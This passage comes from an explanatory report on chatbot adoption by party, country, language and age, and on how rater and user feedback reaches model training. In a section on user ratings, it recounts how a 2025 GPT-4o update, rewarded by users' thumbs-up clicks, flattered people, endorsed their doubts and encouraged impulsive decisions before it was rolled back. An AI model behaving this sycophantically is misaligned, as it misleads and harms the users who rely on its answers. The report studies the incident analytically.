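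The financial advisers' low figure seems to have had more to do with rules than with taste. Among advisers who thought ChatGPT could save them a lot of time, 82% reported an obstacle to using it, compared with 35% of software developers. Across all the occupations, workers who saw the potential for large time savings but didn't plan to use ChatGPT most often cited a need for training (42%) or restrictions from their employer (36%). Humlum and Vestergaard told a random group of workers what experts thought the tool could do for their tasks. This changed the workers' beliefs, but they didn't use ChatGPT any more in the following two weeks than they had before.

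*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a later survey of 25,000 workers in the same occupations, found that chatbot use in late 2024 was more common where employers encouraged it. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one for work and 7% used one daily. Where employers only encouraged use, 76% had used one. Where they also provided training and a company chatbot, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily. These comparisons hold occupation, age, gender and experience constant, but employers chose their own policies, so the policies may not explain all of the differences.

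Firms that looked alike often had different policies. Their age, size, productivity and other recorded traits explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement to use chatbots within occupations. Whether a Danish office clerk started using chatbots therefore depended largely on which firm she worked for. Differences between employers may also contribute to the American party gap. In Gallup's unweighted data, 44% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans said their organisation had brought in AI tools.

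### Party and brand

Even if Republicans and Democrats use chatbots at the same rate overall, they could favor different ones. Grok and Claude are the obvious places to look for such a split, but good figures are hard to find. EMI Research Solutions (2025), a market research company, reports that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had used ChatGPT in the past 30 days. It also reports that 8% of respondents had used Grok and 8% had used Claude, but doesn't break those figures down by party.

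EMI's numbers come from commercial opt-in panels. In the same survey, 74% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in the past month. A couple of months later, only 49% of adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they ever use a chatbot. ChatGPT use also varied widely between EMI's panels, from 36% in one to 71% in another, so a five-point party gap could arise because one panel supplied more of the Republicans. The party mix of each brand's users is best treated as unknown.

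A random sample of ordinary size would settle only part of this. Pew's half-sample for each of the smaller brands would include perhaps 1,200 people from each party. With 8% of adults using Grok, the parties would have to differ by about three points before the difference could be distinguished from chance. A sample of that size could show that one party has largely abandoned a chatbot, but it could not detect a mild lean.

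### Trust and use

Attitudes toward AI are a poor substitute for this missing information. Axios (2026) reports that Republicans are now more likely than Democrats to trust most AI companies, according to the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of corporate reputations. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and is 12 points higher today. Anthropic's scores differ by only one point between the parties. Anthropic had refused to lift safeguards against using its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which angered the Trump administration. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year.

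Gottfried and colleagues found a similar split. In their survey, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, though the parties had hardly differed two years earlier. Yet Democrats were more likely to have heard a lot about chatbots (49% versus 39%) and no less likely to use them. Inferring chatbot use from these attitudes would therefore wrongly suggest that users lean Republican.

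The likely reason is that trust in AI companies responds to political news, while use at work depends on things that change more slowly, such as schooling and the employer's policy. Between 2024 and 2026, a period in which the White House changed hands, the share of Republicans with little confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share among Democrats rose by 20 points, to 74%. Over the same period, the ratio of Democratic to Republican frequent users at work fell only from 1.38 to 1.20.

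Distrust could still affect the training data in a way these surveys would miss. A Democrat who needs ChatGPT for her job but dislikes OpenAI has a reason to refuse to let it train on her conversations and to avoid rating its responses. If many Democrats did this, they could be over-represented among heavy users but under-represented among the people whose ratings are used in training.

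## Comparing use across countries and languages

OpenAI reported in June 2026 that over half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English. American surveys therefore cover only a minority of the people who could rate its answers.

Country figures can show how likely a person in a country is to use chatbots, or what share of all chatbot users live there. That share depends on the country's population as well as its rate of use.

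Comparing countries by the share of people who use chatbots can give a very different result from comparing them by number of users. India passed 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, according to SMEStreet's *OpenAI Signals Report Highlights AI Use Trends In India*. That is about 7% of its roughly 1.45 billion people. In Singapore, the OECD.AI team estimates in *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (2026), 63% of the population visited the websites of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in January 2026, or about 3.8 million of its roughly 6 million people. Singapore's share is about nine times India's, but India has about 26 times as many users. The two counts cover different chatbots and periods, but India would still have far more users even if every Singaporean used ChatGPT.

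In the first quarter of 2026, 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) used generative AI, compared with 15.4% in the Global South and 17.8% worldwide, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). These figures imply that the North has about a fifth of the working-age population and about 31% of the users. So roughly seven in ten users live in the South, even though people there are less likely to use generative AI.

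### What each source counts

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In September 2025 Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Australia ranked first by July 2026, with a score above six. Countries rank differently by total use. *Where people use Claude AI the most* (Wanyoike, 2026) reports that the United States accounted for 21.6% of Claude use in 2025, India for 7.2%, and Brazil, Japan and South Korea for 3.7% each.

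These scores measure activity, so a high national score may partly reflect how many programmers a country has. Within the United States, Anthropic found more use per person in states with more computer and mathematical professionals.

OpenAI ranks countries by ChatGPT messages per person. It reported in May that between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, Austria rose from 15th to 11th, Japan from 43rd to 35th, Brazil from 47th to 42nd and Tanzania from 102nd to 96th. The ranks don't show how far apart countries are in messages per person, and they leave out countries where OpenAI does not operate. OpenAI also infers location from internet addresses, so someone who uses a virtual private network to get around a block may count as a user in another country.

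Microsoft tries to count users rather than messages, across many brands, by estimating the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts with diagnostic data from Windows computers and then adjusts for other kinds of device, internet access and population. The United Arab Emirates led in the first quarter of 2026 with 70.1%, followed by Singapore (63.4%), Norway (48.6%), Ireland (48.4%) and France (47.8%). The United States was 21st with 31.3%. It stayed 21st in the second quarter, with 33.0%, according to IT之家's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news item on Microsoft's newest figures.

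Microsoft's figure for the United States is well below that of the Pew survey, in which about half of adults said they use chatbots. Either many people overstate their use or, more likely, the adjusted Windows data miss much of it. Microsoft's figures are therefore more useful for comparing countries than for counting users.

Official surveys aren't limited to one company's products. In a 2025 survey by Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, just under 33% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU said they had used generative AI tools in the previous three months. Respondents could count any brand, including Chinese ones, but some may also have counted the AI summaries in Google's search results. The OECD.AI team's web-traffic estimates, by contrast, are too narrow, because they cover visits to only three chatbot websites and leave out phone apps.

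The OECD.AI team found that its country estimates had a correlation of 0.63 with Eurostat's and 0.78 with Microsoft's. A correlation of 0.63 means one measure accounts for about 40% of the variation in the other. Chatbot use in Singapore is high across the sources, but a difference of two or three points between European neighbours could easily disappear with another method.

The biggest gap in the company rankings is China, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its chatbot. Microsoft does count Chinese products, and its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot, had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, all places with limited access to American services. The Chinese figure may be inaccurate, since Windows data could easily miss apps that people use only on their phones.

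Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) gives Microsoft's AI adoption rates for the first half of 2025 as 15.4% in China and 26.3% in the United States. China has about four and a half times as many working-age people, so even at the lower rate it would have had about 2.6 times as many users. Hardly any users in China could have rated an answer from ChatGPT or Claude. Several Chinese tools, in turn, get more than 90% of their traffic from within China (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025). The skew in one company's user base can therefore differ a lot from the skew among chatbot users worldwide.

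### Income, and the countries that don't fit

People in richer countries generally use chatbots more. Liu and colleagues, who studied web traffic for the World Bank, estimated that 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. The two middle groups are probably so close partly because China, an upper-middle-income country, has a huge number of internet users without normal access to ChatGPT.

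Many people in poor countries can't try a chatbot because they have no internet access. In Microsoft's figures, 65.7% of people in the Global South have internet access, compared with 90.1% in the North. Dividing each region's rate of AI use by its rate of internet access gives the share of people with access who use AI, which is about 23% in the South and 31% in the North. Among people with access, those in the North are thus 1.3 times as likely to use AI, compared with 1.8 times in the whole population. This calculation probably overstates the importance of access, because Microsoft already uses internet access to scale up its estimates.

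Income also leaves much of the difference in use between countries unexplained. Qatar is about as rich as the United Arab Emirates, but its rate of use is 41.8%, compared with 70.1% in the Emirates. At the end of 2025, Jordan's rate (27.0%) was almost the same as Finland's (27.3%), although Finland's income per head is roughly ten times as high. IT-Online reports that South Africa ranked 46th in early 2026 with 23.1%, two places above Japan. Microsoft attributes the Emirates' lead partly to a national AI strategy that began in 2017 and to public trust in AI, which is about 67% there and 32% in the United States. That is plausible, but we can't tell from one country's history which of its policies mattered.

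The ranking of countries changes again for more advanced features. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* places Vietnam and Pakistan among the world's top users of agentic tools, which carry out tasks in several steps.

### Whether the gap is closing

Microsoft describes a widening divide between North and South, while OpenAI describes a narrowing one. They disagree mostly because they use different measures. The table uses Microsoft's figures, and those for the second quarter of 2026 come from a report by IT之家.

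| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in percentage points grew by more than a quarter, but the ratio hardly changed. The North's share of users therefore stayed at about 30% or 31%, and the makeup of a rater pool changed very little.

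OpenAI's evidence covers relative growth and rank. Weekly ChatGPT use has grown fastest since July 2023 in countries that score lower on the Human Development Index, a measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy. But a country where weekly use rises from 1% to 3% has tripled its rate while gaining only two percentage points. In the second quarter of 2026, Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed furthest in OpenAI's ranking, so some middle-income countries seem to be catching up with others.

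World totals can also hide skews within countries. OpenAI finds that masculine names dominate among ChatGPT's users in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali, and feminine names in Brazil, Colombia and Poland. A pool drawn from all six countries could have equal numbers of men and women and still contain few Pakistani women. The OECD.AI team estimates that men in South Korea are nearly twice as likely as women to use chatbots. The age gap is more consistent. Across the 37 countries the team studied, over half of people aged 25 to 34 used one of the three chatbots in February 2026, compared with about 8% of people aged 65 and over.

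### Language as a second skew

Language affects use even among people with similar incomes and internet connections. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that countries where most people speak a language with little digital text, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict. The World Bank found in 2024 data that English fluency goes with more chatbot use, though not necessarily with more use of other generative AI tools or more overall web traffic. The obstacle may be having to read and write English, which chatbots require more than image generators do. Better internet connections in fluent countries would explain the finding less well, because they should have raised web traffic too.

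South Korea is Microsoft's main example of how use changes when models get better at a language. On questions from the country's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. The share of working-age Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026. The models' better Korean surely helped, but the government was promoting AI in the same period, and a craze for cartoon-style pictures brought in millions of first-time users in April 2025. The national total doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

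Japan's experience is similar. GPT-3.5 scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English on a broad knowledge test, and GPT-4o scored nine points lower. GPT-5's scores in the two languages were within two points of each other on a harder version of the test. Japan's rate of use rose by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. But the knowledge tests mostly check whether a model picks the right answer. A model can do that while writing stiff or oddly formal Japanese, and raters' preferences matter most for tone.

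A language that chatbots handle badly can lose ratings because fewer of its speakers use chatbots and because some who do use them write in English instead. In an invented country of 200 people, everyone shares such a first language, and half also know English. Thirty of the 100 English speakers use a chatbot, compared with 10 of the other 100, so people who speak only the first language are half the population but a quarter of the users. If 15 of the bilingual users write in English to get better answers, only 25 of the country's 40 users write in their first language.

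Counting users by country or by the language they type would miss this. OpenAI assigns each person the language they use in the most messages, so all 15 of those bilingual users would count as English users. They may also judge answers differently from native speakers. Someone reading in a second language might care more about simple wording and less about style, though that is a guess.

### Where users live and where paid raters live

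Companies that pay raters can choose which countries to hire from. In the best-known example, the contractors who trained InstructGPT were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, a group that looks little like today's ChatGPT users. After English, the leading languages on ChatGPT are now Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Its largest market outside the United States is India, which is outside the regions where most of those contractors lived.

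OpenAI also didn't need heavy chatbot use in a country to find raters there. Indonesia, the most populous country in Southeast Asia, uses Claude at about a third of the rate expected from its population. A company that paid its raters could hire as many speakers of Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language, as it liked, even if almost nobody in Malawi used its chatbot.

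## Tracing whose feedback reaches training

Companies can hire raters anywhere, but feedback clicks come only from people who use the chatbot, let the company train on their conversations, and press a rating button. A group can be underrepresented at each of these steps, and the effects multiply.

### From a person to a training label

Call each recorded judgement, such as a thumbs-up, a label. The number of labels that a group $g$ supplies is

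$$L_g = N_g \times u_g \times m_g \times p_g \times r_g$$

Here $N_g$ is the number of people in the group, $u_g$ the share who use the chatbot, $m_g$ the number of messages each user sends, $p_g$ the share of users who permit training, and $r_g$ the share of answers they rate. The group's share of the labels is $L_g$ divided by the total for all groups.

Among 1,000 Americans under 30 and 1,000 aged 65 or over, 660 of the younger people and 230 of the older ones would use chatbots at the rates in Pew's 2026 survey. The other numbers in this example are invented. Younger users send 20 messages a week, and older users send 10. Training is permitted by 80% of the younger users and 60% of the older ones. Younger users rate 2% of the answers they get, and older users rate 1%.

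| Stage | Under 30 | 65 and over | Older people's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Users | 660 | 230 | 26% |
| Messages a week | 13,200 | 2,300 | 15% |
| Messages open to training | 10,560 | 1,380 | 12% |
| Labels a week | 211 | 14 | 6% |

Younger users supply 15 times as many labels as older users, although no single step favours them by as much as three to one. Older users could instead be the ones who rate more often, but they would have to rate about 15% of the answers they receive, rather than 1%, to supply half of the labels.

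Surveys and company logs give rough estimates of how many people use chatbots and how many messages they send. Companies publish little about which users permit training on their chats or click the feedback buttons, so outsiders can't calculate a real group's share of the labels. Even with those figures, multiplying the averages for each step would give the right share only if each average described the people who had passed the earlier steps. For example, if heavy users are also the most willing to permit training, the average number of messages across all users will be too low for the people who permit it.

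A company can also limit how much each customer contributes to the training data. When OpenAI collected customers' prompts for InstructGPT, it kept only about 200 from each organisation, so a few busy customers couldn't dominate. A similar cap on each person's ratings would limit the influence of heavy users, but it wouldn't add the preferences of people who never use the chatbot.

### Permission to train

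*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues, examines the privacy policies of six leading American AI developers. All six feed users' conversations back into their models, according to *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), an article about the study from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Some of the companies, including OpenAI, let users opt out, and others don't. Anthropic changed its terms in September 2025 and now trains on conversations with Claude unless the user opts out.

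If a company offers no choice, this step can skew the data only by driving away people who object. If it does offer one, the default setting probably matters a great deal. Suppose 20% of younger users and 10% of older users change whatever setting they find. If the company trains by default, 80% of the younger users and 90% of the older ones stay in the data, a small difference. If it trains only on people who opt in, it gets 20% of the younger users and 10% of the older ones, so a younger user is twice as likely to be included. An opt-in rule protects privacy better, but it may well produce a more lopsided sample.

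People who opt out have to know the setting exists and care enough to find it. They are probably more worried about privacy than other users, but there is little evidence on whether they are also older, richer or better educated.

Business accounts are a larger omission, because chatbot companies generally don't train on them unless the customer agrees. This excludes many office workers who use chatbots heavily, which may partly offset the skew towards technology and finance. The data still includes the self-employed, and employees who use a personal account because their firm doesn't provide a chatbot.

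### Ratings from ordinary users

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce one of these requests and presume that the choice will help to train a future reward model. Google is more explicit about AI Studio, a site where developers try out its models. According to its *Feedback* policy, Google uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, written comments and votes between answers to develop its machine learning technologies. Programmers are surely far more common on AI Studio than on the Gemini app, so Google's two products would yield different pools of raters.

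The best evidence that users' ratings reach training comes from a faulty update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

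OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company thought user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

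An invented calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal takes one point off a flattering answer and the user ratings add two. If user ratings count for a quarter of the total reward, the answer scores

$$0.75 \times (-1) + 0.25 \times 2 = -0.25$$

and training discourages flattery. If they count for 40%, it scores $+0.2$ and training encourages flattery, although neither the users nor their opinions have changed. A group's influence on a chatbot therefore depends on how much weight the company gives to each source of feedback, as well as on the group's share of the labels within it. OpenAI did not publish the weights.

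OpenAI missed the problem partly because its tests relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. Before the launch, it gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and their patterns of use. These users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched it anyway. The company began a full rollback on 28 April and later called the launch the wrong decision.

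So users' clicks can help to change a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use. The case is much weaker evidence about uneven use. OpenAI's account doesn't break the ratings down by age, sex or country, and a representative set of users might have rewarded flattery too. Clicks from a more balanced set of users also would not have solved the two problems OpenAI described in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and it conceded that a single default personality couldn't suit all of the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

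### Votes in public arenas

People also rate chatbots on sites that don't belong to any one AI company. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates that Arena had 10 million monthly visitors in June 2026, twice as many as in January, and had collected 82 million votes in total. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI lab uses the ranking and that Arena's paid evaluation service earns about $100 million a year.

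Arena tells visitors in *How It Works* that it shares some of their feedback with model developers to help them build better models. Under an earlier policy, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, offered developers early access to the data that included their own models' answers. Arena removes identifying details before it shares conversations, so developers probably learn little about who voted.

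Votes can affect a chatbot even if nobody trains on them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. If a company then releases the winning version, voters' preferences have helped choose its product. The paper also found that the site showed closed commercial models more often than open ones, which gave the makers of closed models more data and a better chance to tailor models to the site's voters.

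Nobody seems to know much about who those voters are. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that in its early days the site was free, paid nobody and required no registration. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, and warned that this could bias the sample. That was a reasonable guess, but it wasn't based on a survey. Later that year, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) noted that no study had yet described the incentives or behaviour of an average user of such sites. An audience of 10 million a month must include many people who are neither hobbyists nor researchers, though they may not cast most of the votes.

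The site's public records can't settle the question. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the site's log of 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024. The log records the two models, the vote, the time, the language of the prompt and some details of the conversation. It identifies each voter only by a scrambled code made from a network address, and doesn't include age, sex, occupation or country.

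*Chatbot Arena* tested the quality of its votes by having experts judge 160 pairs of answers again, using a search engine to check the facts. The experts agreed with the ordinary voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with one another 79% to 90% of the time. But the experts were graduate students at Berkeley, so the test can't show whether retired people or people without degrees would have voted the same way.

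Chen and colleagues also found that voters' standards changed. Visitors to the site could vote that both answers were bad, and for the same pair of unchanged models, the share who did so rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month among those seen over at least a month. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, so tiring of the site was not the only cause. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to rising expectations as better models came out.

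Their choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. If ordinary ratings behave the same way, a thumbs-down from 2024 means something different from one in 2023, even from the same person. A preference between two answers keeps its meaning better. A company that mixes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from different years may therefore have data that is skewed over time as well as between groups.

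### Volunteers and contractors

In 2023, volunteers made OpenAssistant, an openly available set of conversations and ratings for training chatbots. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 13,500 people contributed about 153,000 messages in 35 languages, along with 461,292 quality ratings. The volunteers also ranked competing answers to the same prompt. Unusually, the project asked its volunteers about themselves. Among those who answered, 89.1% were male and the median age was 26.

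Only 270 people, or 2% of the volunteers, answered the survey. The project announced it on Discord, a chat service, so people who were active there at the time were the most likely to see it. They were probably the keenest contributors, and likely supplied a lot of the data. The survey may therefore describe the people who produced the dataset better than it describes everyone who signed up.

A small number of enthusiasts did in fact supply much of it, encouraged by a system of points and leaderboards. This kind of concentration makes a large rater pool less informative than it looks. Imagine 100 raters, ten of whom give 50 ratings each while the other 90 give one each. The effective sample size is

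$$\frac{(10 \times 50 + 90 \times 1)^2}{10 \times 50^2 + 90 \times 1^2} \approx 14$$

The pool's ratings estimate the public's average taste about as precisely as ratings from 14 people who each gave the same number, assuming the ten enthusiasts have ordinary tastes.

Publicity also affected who took part. OpenAssistant grew out of the English-speaking open-source community, but its data includes a great many Spanish messages because prominent figures in Spanish-language machine learning promoted the project to their followers.

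Paying raters gives a company more control over who takes part. For InstructGPT, OpenAI found contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It checked that candidates agreed with its researchers, tested how well they wrote answers to delicate prompts, and asked for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted the team to cover a broad range of these topics and groups, but it couldn't legally hire people by demographic traits.

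Nineteen of OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors answered an anonymous survey. Fourteen were under 35 and none was 65 or older. Seventeen had a degree, and men and women were about equally common. Of the 18 who gave a nationality, four were Filipino, four Bangladeshi and three American. (Lodoen and Orchard say half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, slightly more than the survey's 44%.) So OpenAI got a young, highly educated pool without relying on clicks, perhaps because such people are more likely to take freelance work on a computer.

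A paid rater's labels depend on instructions as well as personal taste. OpenAI told the InstructGPT contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data. In the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same person could therefore choose one answer during training and the other during evaluation. Strict instructions like these should reduce the effect of a skewed pool of raters on the matters they cover, but raters can still follow their own taste on everything else.

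Anthropic selected its early raters for their writing skills, on the theory that good writers would be better judges. The raters were mostly white, according to Lodoen and Orchard. Anthropic's researchers found that the raters agreed with each other only 63% of the time.

Much less is publicly known about the people who rate answers now. AI companies hire specialists, such as doctors and programmers, to judge answers in their own fields, usually through contractors. Doctors as a group have far more education and income than the public. Those who check whether medical advice is correct may also be judging whether it is too blunt or too long.

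*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes paid raters as part of managed production systems with their own rules for hiring, training and pay. The datasets available to outside researchers usually leave out working conditions such as workload and breaks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stressed raters judge differently, and that shared conditions could push many raters in the same direction. They propose ways to test this but have no results yet. If they are right, a pool of raters that matched the public in age and education could still give unrepresentative ratings.

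### Raters who have never used a chatbot

For someone who never uses a chatbot, $u_g$ is zero, so the number of clicks is zero however large the other terms are. A company that wants this person's judgement has to ask for it. The obvious place to ask is a crowdwork site, where people do small online tasks for pay. Researchers have long used these sites to collect ratings.

For *Attention to Non-Adopters* (2025), Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues tested how many non-adopters they would find on Prolific, a site that many researchers use to recruit participants. In September 2025 they recruited 500 Americans there, using its standard sampling and no extra filters. Fewer than 5% had never used a chatbot. By comparison, a Pew survey from June 2025 found that 66% of American adults had never used ChatGPT.

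These two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because someone who had used only Gemini would count as a user on Prolific but as a non-user of ChatGPT in Pew's survey. Chatbots have also spread since then. But about half of American adults still told Pew in February 2026 that they don't use chatbots, so a pool like the one on Prolific would have roughly a tenth as many non-adopters as a representative sample of the same size. Some crowdworkers may have tried chatbots to finish their tasks faster.

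Zhou and colleagues also wanted to know what these missing people would ask for. In spring 2024 they interviewed 23 people in nine states, aged 19 to 67, with little or no experience of chatbots. Fourteen had never used one. Earlier trials had shown that non-adopters find it very hard to imagine uses for a chatbot, and that showing them the standard uses influences what they suggest. So the researchers first asked about the most difficult and tedious parts of people's lives, then demonstrated ChatGPT.

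Over half of the interviewees brought up domestic work, including the planning it takes. One struggled to find a time when a mixed group of schoolchildren could all meet. Others wanted help with insurance, immigration rules or personal finance, and one couldn't find an adviser who understood pensions like hers. Basic technology was a common obstacle. One person had been unable to find a dentist for almost two years, partly because of online booking systems, and another had dropped out of a nursing degree because she wasn't comfortable with computers.

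For a larger comparison, Zhou and colleagues surveyed 230 people on Prolific in spring 2025. They recruited enough non-adopters to compare the groups, ending up with 94 regular users and 136 non-adopters. The non-adopters included people who used chatbots only every few months, and just 38 of the 136 had never used one. Each person picked the three most important tasks in their work and personal lives from a list of ten.

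Non-adopters were over four times as likely as regular users to pick physical tasks, such as cleaning, cooking and yard work, and 60% more likely to pick caring for others. Regular users more often picked creative work, reading and writing, and navigating technology. The technology result seems odd given the interviews, but technology probably matters more in the daily lives of people who use it a lot, even if others find it harder.

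In the survey, women were also 30% less likely than men to be regular users, and rural people were 40% less likely than urban people. Differences by age and income were smaller than in national surveys, probably because the researchers recruited online. Only 18 of the 230 people were 65 or over.

The interviews have similar limits. Zhou and colleagues recruited by email, starting with people in their own communities, and interviewed them by video in English. Nineteen of the 23 interviewees were women. Men were harder to find because more of the men they contacted had already used chatbots. No part of the study included people who avoid computers altogether.

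This may be why the interviewees seem more willing than non-adopters in general. Many said they would like to learn, and one was still waiting for her younger sister to teach her. But in Pew's 2026 survey, six in ten non-adopters called lack of interest a major reason for not using chatbots. People who agree to discuss technology for an hour in exchange for a $30 gift card are probably more curious about it than most non-adopters. Some of the interviewees may also have started using chatbots since 2024.

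The study is good evidence that data from current users leave out some kinds of request, but it doesn't show that non-adopters would rate the same answers differently, because Zhou and colleagues didn't ask them to rate any. People who call cooking important also wouldn't necessarily ask a chatbot about it. Still, a reward model trained on few conversations about coordinating care for an elderly parent has had little chance to learn what a good answer looks like, no matter who rated those conversations.

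### Where human ratings count for less

Human ratings have the least influence on mathematics and code, which programs can check, and on behavior that a company can specify in writing and have an AI judge, such as refusing to help build a weapon. But human taste can still influence training when the checks score two answers equally. An automatic checker gives two correct solutions to an equation the same score, even if one is a terse line of algebra and the other explains each step. If training also uses human ratings, they decide between the two styles, even if the company gives them little weight overall.

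Many of the tasks that non-adopters described have no answer key. Zhou and colleagues propose a test in which someone facing surgery in a week asks how to adjust their routines until then. They would judge the chatbot partly by whether the person felt in control and learned something useful. A program can't check that, and they expect such tasks to need more involvement from the people who would use the answers.

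## Testing whether groups prefer different answers

A rater pool with too few old people distorts a chatbot's answers only if old people prefer different ones. Several research teams have asked people from different groups to judge chatbot answers. Most found modest differences between groups and much disagreement within each group.

### What a sound test requires

Suppose researchers show the same two answers, one short and one long, to 100 people under 35 and 100 people over 65. Sixty of the younger people and 50 of the older ones prefer the short answer. With groups this small, chance could produce a gap of up to about 14 points, so the ten-point gap may be due to chance. With 1,000 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points, so a ten-point gap would be convincing evidence that the groups differ.

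Both groups have to see the same answers. If people ask their own questions, older people might ask about pensions and younger ones about code, and one chatbot might know more about pensions. The groups would then seem to have different tastes when they had only asked different questions. The answers must also differ in a way people care about, since nobody can show a preference between nearly identical answers.

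The next step is to compare the gap between groups with the disagreement within them. In this example, two younger people picked at random would disagree 48% of the time, and a younger and an older person 50% of the time, so age barely helps predict what one person will choose. Age still affects what a reward model learns, because the model is trained on the overall split. The short answer would get 60% of the votes from a pool of younger raters and 55% from an evenly mixed pool.

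### Rating the same pool of answers

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, came close to this design. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender. The answers came from a small open model without safety filters, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as, for example, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

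According to the paper, men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. (The abstract gives 27.9% for the second result, but the paper's tables give that figure for sensitivity.) These percentages come from odds ratios, which make the gaps sound larger than they are. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, their odds would be 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by men's odds ratio of 0.821 gives 0.55, which means that about 35% of men would agree, a gap of about five percentage points.

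The table does the same sum for every statistically significant result, always starting from an invented 40% in the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Quality rated | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, if 40% of the comparison group agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | 0.821 | 35% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypically biased | 0.791 | 35% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.271 | 46% |
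| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive | 1.279 | 46% |
| Black raters | White raters | Emotionally aware | 1.436 | 49% |
| Black raters | White raters | Sensitive | 1.582 | 51% |
| Ages 51–60 | Ages 18–30 | Helpful | 0.594 | 28% |

These seven results come from 70 comparisons, and chance alone would produce three or four significant results at the usual threshold. Only three would clearly survive a strict correction for multiple tests: men on stereotypes, Black raters on sensitivity, and people in their fifties on helpfulness. The two best-known results, on toxicity and emotional awareness, would not, so although they may well be real, they need to be replicated. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

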